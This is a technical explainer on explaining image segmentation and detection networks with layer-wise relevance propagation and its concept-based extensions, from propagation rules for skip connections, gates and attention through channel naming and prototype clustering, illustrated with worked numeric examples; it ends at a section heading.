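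A UNet's decoder places copies of the encoder's channels next to its own. This needs no special rule, because the relevance of each copied channel passes directly back to the encoder. *Applying Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation on U-Net Architectures* (Weinberger, Fröhler and colleagues, 2025) explains whole segmentations of fibre-reinforced plastic, pedestrians and lungs in this type of network. The paper applies a threshold and a logarithmic scale to make the relevance values visible. On such a scale, a region that looks twice as bright can have far more than twice the relevance.

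### Sharing relevance at skip connections

A skip connection carries a layer's input past one or more layers and adds it to their output. Dreyer and colleagues insert a separate module for each addition so that they can apply a rule there that divides relevance in proportion to the two terms. If the skip connection supplies 3 and the bypassed layers supply 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1.

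Otsuki and colleagues use absolute values instead. With $h_s$ for the output of the skip connection and $h_m$ for that of the block, the skip connection receives

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

and the block receives the rest. The two rules differ when the terms have opposite signs. For terms of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, the proportional rule gives 3 and −1, while Otsuki and colleagues' rule gives 1.5 and 0.5. This keeps the scores small, but the block gets positive relevance for lowering the value.

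They tested their rule on ResNet-50 classifiers by revealing and deleting pixels in order of relevance. Their score is the area under the class-probability curve for revealing minus the area for deleting. On ImageNet, the new method scored 54.5%, compared with 37.1% for Grad-CAM and 1.1% for the plain LRP baseline, whose heatmaps were often noisy. However, much of the gain comes from rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels, which has nothing to do with skip connections. One variant scored 51.0% with rounding and 37.6% without it, about the same as Grad-CAM. Among the rounded versions, splitting relevance equally instead of by ratio lowered the score from 54.5% to 51.7%, and sending no relevance through unmodified skip connections lowered it to 51.0%. So splitting by ratio helps, but by less than the comparison with plain LRP suggests.

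### Channels that account for only part of a prediction

Skip connections let relevance bypass a layer, so a channel's share of that layer's relevance can overstate its share of the prediction. Suppose a block receives a quarter of the relevance and the skip connection three quarters. A channel inside the block with 20% of its layer's relevance then accounts for only 5% of the prediction. Rescaling the channel scores to add up to 100% makes images easier to compare but hides this difference.

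This problem affects published examples. For the bus segmentation in DeepLabV3+, Dreyer and colleagues show channels from the last convolution inside a residual block, and many of their YOLOv6 examples come from one of several parallel branches. These channels may well be the most important in their layer, but other paths carry part of the evidence. An analyst who wants to account for the whole prediction can collect relevance after the paths are added together, as long as a longer skip connection doesn't also bypass that point.

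Dreyer and colleagues found that the effect of switching off channels varied strongly between layers, which they attributed to shortcut connections. In the UNet, the deeper encoder layers had less relevance overall. They concluded that the network detects a large part of its features in the earlier layers, whose channels reach the decoder directly.

### RepVGG branches and interpolation

A RepVGG block in YOLOv6 applies a 3 × 3 convolution and a 1 × 1 convolution to the same input and adds the results. Some blocks also add a batch-normalised copy of the input. All these operations are linear after training, so a single 3 × 3 convolution can replace them. Its filter is the sum of the branches' filters, with the 1 × 1 filter surrounded by zeros to make it 3 × 3.

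Fusing the branches removes apparent contradictions between their weights. If an input has a weight of 2 in one branch and −1.5 in the other, it looks like strong evidence both for and against the feature. After fusion it has a weight of 0.5, which is its actual effect. Dreyer and colleagues fuse only the first block, the stem. In later blocks they keep the branches separate and divide relevance between them at the addition, as they do for skip connections. Where a branch contains only BatchNorm, with no convolution to absorb it, they use the epsilon rule.

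Segmentation networks also have to enlarge their feature maps. Bilinear interpolation does this by computing each new cell as a weighted average of neighbouring old cells, with weights that depend only on position. Heydari and colleagues therefore treat it as a linear layer and apply the epsilon rule. Suppose a new cell takes 0.75 of an old cell with value 4 and 0.25 of one with value 8. The contributions are 3 and 2, so the old cells receive 60% and 40% of the new cell's relevance. Without a rule, the gradient would split the relevance 75 to 25 whatever the cells' values, so even a cell with value zero would receive a share. Both splits add up to the correct total, so this is another error the conservation check can't detect.

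### The gates in PIDNet

Multiplying two feature maps is a harder problem. PIDNet has three branches, one for fine detail, one for context and one for boundaries. Xu and colleagues added the third because fusing detail and context directly can let large surrounding regions overwhelm small objects and edges. At each position, the final fusion computes

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sigmoid}(v_d), \qquad \mathrm{out} = f\big((1-\sigma)\,v_i + \sigma\,v_p\big)$$

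where $v_p$, $v_i$ and $v_d$ are the outputs of the detail, context and boundary branches, and $f$ stands for further layers. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Near a boundary, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and detail dominates. Elsewhere context does.

The two terms inside $f$ form a sum, which LRP can split. But each term is a product of a signal and a gate, and a product has no separate contributions to share relevance between. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal. For $y = x \cdot \sigma(g)$, they set

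$$R_x = R_y, \qquad R_g = 0$$

They argue that the gate only modulates the signal, so $R_y$ already reflects its effect. They take the rule from *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which concerns recurrent networks whose gates control what the network keeps from one step of a sequence to the next. That paper justifies the rule by this role of the gates and by a mathematical derivation for the standard LSTM. PIDNet's signals are ordinary feature maps and lack the bounded activation that an LSTM's signals usually have, so the derivation doesn't automatically apply to them.

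Take a position where the detail signal is 8, the context signal is 2 and the gate is half open, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The two gated signals contribute 4 and 1, and the fused value is 5. If its relevance is also 5, the detail branch receives 4, the context branch 1 and the boundary branch nothing. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) lists two other ways to divide a product, which give different results here:

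| Rule for the product | Detail signal | Context signal | Boundary gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Half each | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| In proportion to the values of signal and gate | 3.76 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Now suppose a shadow resembles an edge and raises the gate to 0.9. The contributions become 7.2 and 0.2, and the fused value rises from 5 to 7.4. The boundary branch caused the entire increase, but the explanation now assigns 97% of the relevance to detail, 3% to context and still nothing to the boundary branch. The gate's effect does show up in the relevance of the signals, as Heydari and colleagues say, but the explanation doesn't identify the gate as the cause, so the analyst would look for the error in the detail branch.

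*GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) raises a similar objection for a network that analyses brain scans. It acknowledges that earlier LSTM work found the signal-only rule more suitable than two alternatives, but argues that the signal and the gate both contribute to its own network's result. It shares relevance between them according to their absolute values, which for positive numbers is the same as the table's last row. This rule makes more sense when the signal and the gate have similar ranges. In PIDNet, making the signals ten times larger and the next weights ten times smaller would leave the output unchanged but cut the gate's relevance from 0.44 to 0.05.

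*MambaLRP* (2024) uses the half-and-half rule for a newer family of sequence models. The rule doesn't depend on scale, but here it gives the gate positive relevance even when opening the gate lowers the fused value, which happens wherever the context signal is the larger one. None of the three rules measures what the gate changed.

Under the signal-only rule, every channel in PIDNet's boundary branch has zero relevance for every prediction. Neither paper states this, but it follows from the network's equations. The branch's output $v_d$ enters the final fusion only through the sigmoid. A lighter version of the fusion adds ungated routes for the detail and context branches, but not for the boundary branch. During training, the boundary branch also feeds a separate boundary prediction, which the finished network drops. Relevance therefore reaches the image only through the other two branches,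 although Heydari and colleagues describe their extension as covering "the entire computation graph".

On average, the missing branch has a modest effect on accuracy. When Xu and colleagues added a boundary branch and its fusion module to two older networks, mean intersection over union on Cityscapes rose from 75.4% to 76.7% in one and from 79.5% to 80.0% in the other. But they designed the branch for edges and small objects, which are what an analyst examines when investigating a wrongly drawn outline.

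Heydari and colleagues' measurements can't show whether the rule is adequate. They switched channels off only in PIDNet's last four convolutional layers, after the branches merge, because they found it unclear how to evaluate concepts in parallel layers. Relevance reaches those layers before it reaches the gates of the final fusion, so any gate rule would have produced the same scores.

An analyst can examine the gate separately by starting a second LRP pass from $v_d$ at the pixels in question. The heatmap shows what opened or closed the gate. *GAMER-MRIL* similarly starts from its attention weights instead of the class logits. A simpler test is to set the gate to a fixed value, run the network again and see whether the error disappears.

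### Attention and detection transformers

Attention layers pose the same problem on a larger scale. A transformer represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens, typically one for each small region. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted sum of value vectors computed from all the tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The network computes the weights $a_{ij}$ by comparing a query vector from token $i$ with a key vector from each token $j$ and applying a softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the signal-only rule for this case, with the attention weight as the gate and the value vector as the signal. The formula is then an ordinary weighted sum. The drawback, as in PIDNet, is that features that only determine where attention goes receive no relevance through that layer.

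AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead divides relevance between the attention weights and the values, and carries the weights' share back through the softmax. Other researchers have since adopted its rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, applies them to models that combine images and text.

Work on detectors took a different route. DETR, a detection transformer, passes an image through a convolutional backbone and a transformer encoder. A decoder then compares a fixed set of object queries with the encoded image, and each query can produce one detection. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, follow the attention layers forwards and keep a table $R$ of how much each token depends on every other. For a self-attention layer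 the update is

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

$A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to them, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the layer's attention heads. $R$ starts as the identity matrix because every token initially depends only on itself, and adding the old $R$ accounts for the skip connection. Another rule links the decoder's queries to the image tokens, so each detection gets its own row of scores for the image regions.

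These scores are gradient-weighted attention, not LRP relevance. They don't add up to the class score, and they stop at the encoder's tokens, so they don't cover channels in the convolutional backbone. An earlier method by the same researchers used LRP to weight the attention heads, which Eshghi and colleagues note requires careful tracking of relevance through the transformer's components. Dropping LRP made little difference in tests on an image classifier.

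Chefer and colleagues tested the method on DETR by turning heatmaps for the 5,000 validation images of MS COCO into segmentation masks. Average precision was 13.1, against 7.2 for the earlier LRP-based method and 2.3 for Grad-CAM. They lowered the overlap needed for a match from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. Heatmaps also score higher when they cover the object, so a correct explanation would score lower if the detection relied on the background.

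Later work on DETR-type detectors hasn't closed the gap. *EIVE* (2026) uses the link between queries and objects to produce a heatmap for each object in the forward pass, without gradients or repeated masking, but it doesn't use LRP. A literature search found only two methods that use LRP on such a detector. Both are in the comparison by Chefer and colleagues, where one of them scored 7.2, and both use LRP only to weight DETR's attention heads. The search found no paper that traces relevance through a DETR-type detector back to the pixels, and none that applies LRP to Segment Anything, Meta's general-purpose segmentation model. AttnLRP and the rules for convolutional layers could be a starting point for both, but concept explanations of these models would need their own tests.

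### Software

The main tools are open source and run on PyTorch. Zennit provides the LRP rules and canonization, and zennit-crp adds explanations by channel. Dreyer and colleagues published the L-CRP code with model checkpoints for their four networks and for SSD trained on MS COCO 2014. A preprocessing script must analyse the dataset before another script can draw explanations, but users of the supplied checkpoints can download the preprocessing results instead.

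For a new architecture, most of the work is finding every operation that needs a rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which is meant to reduce this work by applying rules to the elementary operations in PyTorch's record of the calculation instead of to whole layers. If an operation needs a forward value that isn't available yet, the method postpones that step until it is. This could spare users from writing a module for every new block, but someone still has to choose how to divide a product's relevance among its factors.

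## Breaking an explanation into concepts

LRP merges the contributions of all the channels into one heatmap by the time relevance reaches the pixels. CRP keeps these contributions separate by treating each channel as a concept and using the relevance that LRP has already assigned to it during the backward pass.

### One logit, several heatmaps

Suppose a detector gives a box a car logit of 4, and one of its layers has just three channels, which respond to wheels, windows and road. The analyst starts from the logit and runs LRP back to that layer. Each channel now has a grid of relevance values, and adding up the grid gives the channel's relevance:

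$$R_c = \sum_{p,q} R_{(p,q,c)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the row and column in the grid of channel $c$. Suppose the wheel channel has a relevance of 1.5 at the front wheel and 1.0 at the rear wheel, for a total of 2.5. If the window channel's total is 1.0 and the road channel's is 0.5, the concept relevance vector of this prediction is (2.5, 1.0, 0.5). Sorting it ranks the channels by relevance.

To find out which pixels the wheel channel's 2.5 comes from, the analyst sets the relevance of the other two channels to zero and continues the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues write this as a filter on the basic LRP formula:

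$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,j)} = \frac{z_{i(p,q,j)}}{z_{(p,q,j)}} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta} \delta_{jc} \cdot R_{(p,q,j)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of selected channels in the layer. The sum is 1 if channel $j$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't. A unit in a selected channel therefore passes on its relevance in the usual proportions, and every other unit in the layer passes on nothing. Layers without a selection propagate relevance as before. Choosing one class logit at the start is the same operation applied to the output layer.

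An analyst can combine filters. Selecting two channels in one layer gives the sum of their heatmaps, while selecting one channel in each of two layers means that only relevance passing through both channels reaches the image. L-CRP uses the same filter for detectors and segmentation networks, and only the starting array differs between them.

Repeating the filtered pass for each channel might give the following relevances for the car:

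| Image region | Wheel channel | Window channel | Road channel | Full heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Windows | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bodywork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Road surface | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Each row adds up to the full heatmap because LRP divides relevance in fixed proportions, so sending down 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 separately has the same effect as sending down all 4 at once.

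The channel heatmaps add up to the full heatmap only if they cover every channel in the layer and no path bypasses the layer. If a skip connection carried 1 of the 4 units past it, the three heatmaps would add up to 3. For their sum to equal the logit as well, stabilisers and biases must not absorb any relevance. If biases above the layer absorb 0.4, the channels share only 3.6. If biases below it absorb some too, the wheel heatmap totals less than 2.5, but the channel heatmaps still add up to the full heatmap because both lose the same total amount.

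The brightest part of a heatmap doesn't always belong to the channel with the largest total relevance. In a picture of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more to the prediction than the eye did, although the eye stood out in the ordinary heatmap. The eye's smaller total was concentrated on a few pixels, while the fur's was spread over the body. Totals can also mislead under rules that allow negative relevance. A channel with 3 in one place and −3 in another totals zero and drops to the bottom of the ranking, even though it affected the prediction in both places.

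### Reference images

A heatmap for channel 2 shows where the channel's evidence lies, but the analyst still has to find out that the channel responds to wheels. The usual way is to look through a dataset for the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues look for the images in which the channel was most relevant instead, a procedure they call relevance maximization. They score each image $x$ by one of

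$$T_{\mathrm{sum}}(x) = \sum_{p,q} R_{(p,q,c)}(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_{\max}(x) = \max_{p,q} R_{(p,q,c)}(x)$$

and keep the few images with the highest scores, for example 8 or 12. The sum favours images that contain the feature in many places, and the maximum favours a single strong instance.

Choosing images by activation and choosing them by relevance can give different results, because relevance also depends on how the later layers use the activation. Suppose the wheel channel reaches an activation of 9 on a wall clock and 6 on a car. The later layers might barely use the channel to predict "clock", because the hands and digits are enough to identify it, but rely heavily on the channel to predict "car". The car would then rank first by relevance, even though the clock has the higher activation.

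A real example is channel 361 in a late layer of a VGG-16 image classifier. The images with the highest activation suggested that it responds to white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network mainly used it for white strokes in the written characters of watermarks. Relevance also depends on the class being explained, so the analyst can collect a separate set of images for each class. For classes such as "safe", "whistle" and "mosquito net", channel 361 detected watermarks. For "puma" it detected whiskers, and for "spiderweb" the web itself.

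Images chosen by relevance explain a prediction better, but they show less of what the channel responds to. The wall clock shows that the channel also responds to round things that aren't wheels, which an analyst would want to know before using the detector in a new setting. Choosing images by relevance also depends on LRP being right. If a propagation rule sends relevance to the wrong channel, the reference images will make the mistake look convincing.

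Whole photographs contain many things besides the feature, so Achtibat and colleagues crop each one to the area that affects the most active unit. They can then compute the channel's own heatmap for the crop, smooth it and black out everything below a threshold, such as 40% of the highest value. In one of their examples, this left only the orange and red parts of the pictures, which made the common feature obvious. But the threshold also removes weaker evidence, so a channel that responds to a wheel on asphalt could be illustrated by wheels alone.

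### A sheep and a bus

Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain YOLOv5's detection of a sheep. The ordinary heatmap highlights the head and the middle of the body. The two most relevant channels in the layer they examined respond to bright fur and to a face seen from the front with an ear sticking out on either side. From this, an analyst might expect the detector to have more trouble with a shorn sheep or one seen from behind, which the heatmap alone wouldn't suggest.

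When DeepLabV3+ segmented a bus, the heatmap covered the whole vehicle. The top two channels responded to wheels and to the combination of yellow and black typical of American school buses. If the network relies heavily on those colours, it may segment a white city bus less well. The explanation covers only one picture and two channels, so it can't show whether this is the case, but an analyst could recolour the bus in the picture and see how the mask changes.

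### Which layer, and how many channels

Features in later layers are usually easier to name, but there is no rule for picking a layer. Achtibat and colleagues chose theirs arbitrarily from the upper, middle and lower parts of their networks for illustration. Adding up the relevance of channels from different layers can count the same relevance twice, because it passes through each layer. If a wheel channel has a relevance of 2.5 and a channel for curved edges in an earlier layer has 1.2, much of the 1.2 may already be included in the 2.5.

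An analyst can find out what a channel is made of by passing its relevance to a lower layer and ranking the channels there by how much they receive. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a channel they had named "animal on branch", using a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. The relevance went to lower channels for horizontal wood and for something brown and knobby, and to others for colourful feathers and threads, which supports the name, at least for this photograph.

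The analyst can also rank channels for one part of the picture by adding up each channel's heatmap over that part. In a picture of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the most relevant channels were those for a red spot and black eyes on the head, and two channels for dots on the body. The red channel ranked second on the tail, which has a red stripe that a viewer could easily miss. For a segmentation network, the same calculation could be limited to the area around a badly drawn outline.

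How many channels the analyst needs to inspect depends on how widely the relevance is spread. Dreyer and colleagues (2022) ranked the channels by the size of their scores and counted how many it took to reach 80% of the total. The table gives the average over about 20 layers in each network:

| Score used for ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, z+ rule | 27.2% | 42.9% | 53.0% | 21.9% |
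| Relevance, gamma rule | 22.2% | 34.1% | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| Relevance, epsilon rule | 26.6% | 37.9% | 35.1% | 22.5% |
| Mean activation | 58.7% | 52.1% | 54.3% | 49.2% |

Relevance is more concentrated than activation in every network, but even the lowest figure, 17.8%, is about 91 channels in a YOLOv6 layer with 512. The published bus explanation used the z+ rule and shows two channels from a layer with 2,048. If that layer is typical of DeepLabV3+, covering 80% of the relevance would take nearly 900 channels.

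A reader cannot study 900 sets of reference images and may only be able to take in about five. In the user study by Achtibat and colleagues, participants already rated CRP's explanations as less clear than simpler heatmaps. A sensible compromise is to show the top few channels and their share of the layer's relevance, and to label the rest as unexplained. In the car example, showing only the wheel channel would cover 62.5% of the relevance. If a published example ranks the channels without giving their shares, readers cannot tell whether the top two carry most of the evidence or very little.

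### Channels with several meanings

The main objection to treating a channel as a concept is that one channel can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error and doesn't reward giving each channel a single meaning. If the "wheel" channel also responds to dinner plates, its relevance of 2.5 doesn't by itself show that the detector used wheels.

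A channel that responds to unrelated objects may still have one visual meaning, even if people have no everyday word for it. In YOLOv6, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same channel-level texture in blankets on beds, in birds' feathers and in the water around boats, which all have a rippled surface. Similarly, watermarks, whiskers and webs all consist of thin pale lines.

In such cases, CRP can often tell the uses apart. The heatmap shows which part of this image the channel responded to, and the reference images for the predicted class show what the network usually uses the channel for in that class. This helps explain a prediction but doesn't help repair the network. If an engineer deleted channel 361 to stop the classifier from using watermarks, the classifier might get worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting only the affected classes.

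A more radical approach is to stop treating each channel as a concept. The activations of all channels at one position in a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per channel. A concept could then be any direction in that space, which corresponds to a particular mixture of channels. Several channels may encode a feature together, and each of them may also contribute to other mixtures.

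CRP extends easily to directions. Suppose two channels respond to buttons, one mostly to round buttons and the other mostly to square keys. Their activations are 6 and 2, and the score for "remote control" is the first minus the second, or 4. Under the basic LRP rule, the channels receive relevances of 6 and −2. An analyst can also describe these activations by their average, 4, and half their difference, 2. The score is twice the half-difference, so the direction for "buttons in general" receives 0 and the direction for "rounder than square" receives all 4. Both descriptions add up to 4, and both are correct. The second is arguably easier to understand, because it shows that the presence of buttons didn't favour either class.

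The numbers are invented, but Achtibat and colleagues describe a similar group of channels in a VGG-16 classifier. Four channels had similar activations on pictures of keyboards and remote controls. For a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for laptop keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel was active in both cases but received almost no relevance. Merging the four channels because their activations were similar would have hidden the distinction the network was using.

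The example also shows that the relevance scores depend on which directions the analyst picks, which is a difficulty because there are infinitely many. Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use single channels because these give the most detailed breakdown, and they mention directions as a possible extension. Analysts can find suitable directions with sparse autoencoders or collections of labelled images, but each method has its own problems.

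### Measuring how clear a channel is

An analyst who keeps to channels can at least check which ones are hard to interpret. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate this with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors so that similar content gets similar vectors. SemanticLens takes the image crops that activate a channel most and passes each one through a model of this kind. The channel's clarity is the average similarity between the resulting vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

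$$I_{\mathrm{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(v_a, v_b)$$

Clarity alone can't distinguish a vague channel from one with two specific meanings. Suppose a channel's crops show two wheels and two dinner plates, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between the pairs. Its clarity, the average over all six comparisons, is 0.5. A vague channel whose four crops all have a similarity of 0.5 to each other gets the same clarity. SemanticLens therefore sorts the crops into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and defines polysemanticity as one minus the similarity of the two sums. The polysemanticity is 0.68 for the channel with wheels and plates and 0.33 for the vague channel.

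These scores agree fairly well with human judgement. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the correlation was above 0.74. ResNets had clearer channels than vision transformers, but the narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic ones, perhaps because it has to fit more features into fewer channels. Training with a penalty that keeps most activations near zero improved all the measures.

All of these results come from image classifiers. If they also hold for detectors, the small backbones that engineers choose for speed may be among the hardest to explain channel by channel. SemanticLens also selects its crops by activation, so a channel with a low score might still show a clear role in detecting cars if the analyst looked only at images in which it was relevant for cars. The score also depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, so a channel for thin pale lines could count as polysemantic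 because whiskers and watermarks have little else in common. Dreyer and colleagues (2025) themselves note that very abstract features get low clarity scores.

### Naming a channel

LRP and CRP produce a channel number, a relevance score, a heatmap and a set of example images. A person then looks at the images and chooses a name for the channel, such as "wheel". Achtibat and colleagues say that the names they chose reflect a subjective understanding of the examples. A name is therefore a hypothesis about the channel, and it can be wrong even if every relevance score is right.

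In the car example, the road channel has 0.5 of the 4 units, so the detector appears to base 12.5% of its score on the road. Suppose the "wheel" channel actually responds to the dark strip where a tyre meets the asphalt. Much of its 2.5 units then also depends on the road, and the detector may miss a car on a transporter, but the name "wheel" hides this reliance on the background. A wrong name can also cause a false alarm. If an analyst calls the channel for thin pale lines a "watermark channel" and then finds it in the explanation of a puma, they may wrongly conclude that the detector relies on a watermark.

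SemanticLens can assign names automatically. It compares a channel's average vector with the vectors of a list of words, subtracts the similarity to an empty text, and picks the best match. If no match is good enough, it leaves the channel unnamed. The result depends on the list. In a ResNet-50 classifier, the list had no match for three channels relevant to the class "ox". When Dreyer and colleagues (2025) looked at the pictures, they found that these channels responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. A list written in advance is most likely to omit unexpected features, which are the ones an audit is meant to catch.

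*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead and needs no list. It gives GPT-4o a channel's reference images with heatmaps and asks what visual pattern they share. It then shows the model the image being explained, with the channel's heatmap and name, and asks how the pattern relates to the prediction. Finally, it combines the answers for the five most relevant channels into a short text.

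In one of their examples, GPT-4o named a channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", based on reference images of things like matchsticks and pipes. In a picture of a cheeseburger, the channel's heatmap highlighted the French fries. A reader who saw only the name might suspect that the classifier relies on wooden tables. GPT-4o instead wrote that fries are also long and lie in parallel, and that they are often served with cheeseburgers. It might have been better to drop "wooden" from the name, since the channel evidently responds to things that aren't made of wood.

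The instructions that Kůr and colleagues give the language model make such corrections unlikely. They let the model report that the network recognised the named thing even when it is missing from the highlighted region, as long as the two often appear together in real life. In their example, the picture shows a camel on grass, the channel is named "sand", and the answer should be sand. But there is no sand in the picture, so something else must have activated the channel, and the name is at best incomplete. If the model can find no connection, the instructions treat the concept as irrelevant to the prediction. This contradicts CRP, which selected the channel because of its high relevance, so a bad name is the more likely explanation.

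The text can also make an explanation sound more complete than it is. For a picture of an American chameleon, the system attributed 40.62% to "lizards" and smaller percentages to four other channels. The five figures add up to exactly 100%, so they seem to be shares of those five channels' combined relevance and to leave out the rest of the layer.

Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the text descriptions for eight images. The volunteers agreed in 78% of answers that the description matched a common pattern in the reference images, but in only 61% that it identified the highlighted areas of the image being explained. These figures were 94% and 85% for the most relevant channel, and 70–77% and 52–58% for the second to fifth channels.

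These ratings measure whether the words fit the pictures, so a volunteer could reasonably agree that the reference images show wooden sticks even if the channel doesn't depend on wood. To find out whether it does, the analyst would have to test the channel on new images, such as parallel metal rods and a plain wooden board.

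## Summarising typical decisions as prototypes and spotting unusual ones

A detector may predict thousands of car boxes over a training set, too many for an analyst to study each CRP explanation. PCX, which Dreyer and colleagues (2023) developed for image classifiers, groups the explanations for a class into clusters. The analyst then studies one typical explanation per cluster and compares new predictions with these explanations.

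This typical explanation, the prototype, is a mixture of concepts, such as "mostly wheels, some windows, a little road". In a talk, Lapuschkin (2024), who co-developed the method, contrasts this with the classifier ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are parts of objects.

### From explanations to clusters

The analyst picks a class and a layer, runs the network on the training images and computes a concept relevance vector for each prediction of that class. Dreyer and colleagues then divide each vector by the sum of its absolute values:

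$$\nu'_c = \frac{\nu_c}{\sum_j |\nu_j|}$$

The car in the previous section had relevances of 2.5 for wheels, 1.0 for windows and 0.5 for road, which become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 when divided by their total of 4.0. The division removes the effect of the logit's size, so a high-confidence detection and a low-confidence one with the same proportions of concepts get the same vector. In a segmentation network it also removes the effect of mask size, since larger masks start with more relevance.

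Each vector is a point in a space with one axis per channel, and predictions that rely on similar concepts lie close together. PCX describes the points of class $k$ with a Gaussian mixture model:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i^k = 1$$

Each Gaussian $\mathcal{N}$ describes a cloud of points, densest at its centre $\mu_i^k$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how much each concept varies within the cloud and which concepts vary together. The weight $\lambda_i^k$ is the share of the class that belongs to the cloud. *Gaussian mixture models*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, presents the model as a generalisation of k-means, a simpler algorithm that finds only cluster centres.

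Dreyer and colleagues start the fit from the k-means centres. The fitting procedure then alternates between estimating the probability that each point belongs to each Gaussian and adjusting the Gaussians to fit those estimates. According to the scikit-learn documentation, this always converges, but only to a local optimum, so a different starting point can produce different prototypes.

Every centre $\mu_i^k$ is a prototype. Since it is an average, it usually doesn't match any real image exactly, so PCX illustrates it with the closest training image. *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a short account from Fraunhofer HHI, where the method originated, gives the example of a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, where one prototype of the dog class could correspond to a breed.

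Researchers had previously fitted Gaussians to activation vectors. PCX fits them to relevance vectors instead, so that features the network didn't use don't shift the vectors. Dreyer and colleagues plotted activation and relevance vectors for eight classes of cats and big cats, and the classes overlapped less in the relevance plot.

### Comparing a new prediction with a prototype

PCX computes three things for a new prediction with concept relevance vector $\nu$:

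$$L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu), \qquad \rho^*(\nu) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{k,i}\, \log p_i^k(\nu), \qquad \Delta_i^k(\nu) = \nu - \mu_i^k$$

$L^k$ measures how usual the prediction is for its class, and a low value marks an outlier. $\rho^*$ is the prototype whose own Gaussian $p_i^k$ gives the vector the highest density. $\Delta_i^k$ lists the differences from a prototype, concept by concept. Positive entries mark concepts that the network over-used compared with the prototype, and negative entries mark those it under-used.

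For a single Gaussian, the log-likelihood falls by half of the squared distance

$$d^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

which measures the differences relative to the normal spread of the cluster. If the concepts vary independently, this simply means dividing each difference by that concept's spread, squaring the results and adding them up. Suppose a car prototype is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and every concept has a spread of 0.1:

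| Concept | Prototype | Car A | Difference | Car B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Windows | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Road | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Squared distance | | | 0.5 | | 15.5 |

Car A differs from the cluster's centre by half a spread in both wheels and windows, so $d^2 = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Car B's differences are 3, 2.5 and 0.5 spreads, so $d^2 = 9 + 6.25 + 0.25 = 15.5$. Car B's log-likelihood is therefore 7.5 lower than car A's, and its density is about 1,800 times smaller. If the cluster is Gaussian, about 92% of its members lie further from the centre than car A, and only one in 700 lies further out than car B.

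The differences also suggest what to look for in the image. For car B, the network relied on wheels more than usual and hardly used windows, so something may be hiding the upper half of the car, or the box may surround a stack of tyres.

Treating the concepts as independent is a simplification. When all relevances are positive, the normalised values add up to one, so a larger share for wheels means a smaller share for other concepts. The covariance matrix accounts for such links, which can change the distance considerably. Suppose a tyre channel and a hubcap channel each have a spread of 0.1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 0.1 above the prototype, the squared distance $d^2$ is 1.1. If one is 0.1 above and the other 0.1 below, it is 10. The individual differences are the same size in both cases, so a list of over-used and under-used concepts wouldn't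 explain why only the second prediction looks unusual. Dreyer and colleagues show that $d^2$ can be split into terms for single concepts and terms for pairs, which would identify the unusual combination.

The analyst can also compare a prediction with a prototype of another class, or compare prototypes with each other. In a VGG-16 classifier, eyes mattered about equally for hens and roosters, but red mattered more for roosters and brownish grey mattered more for hens.

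### Unusual predictions can be right, and typical ones can rest on a shortcut

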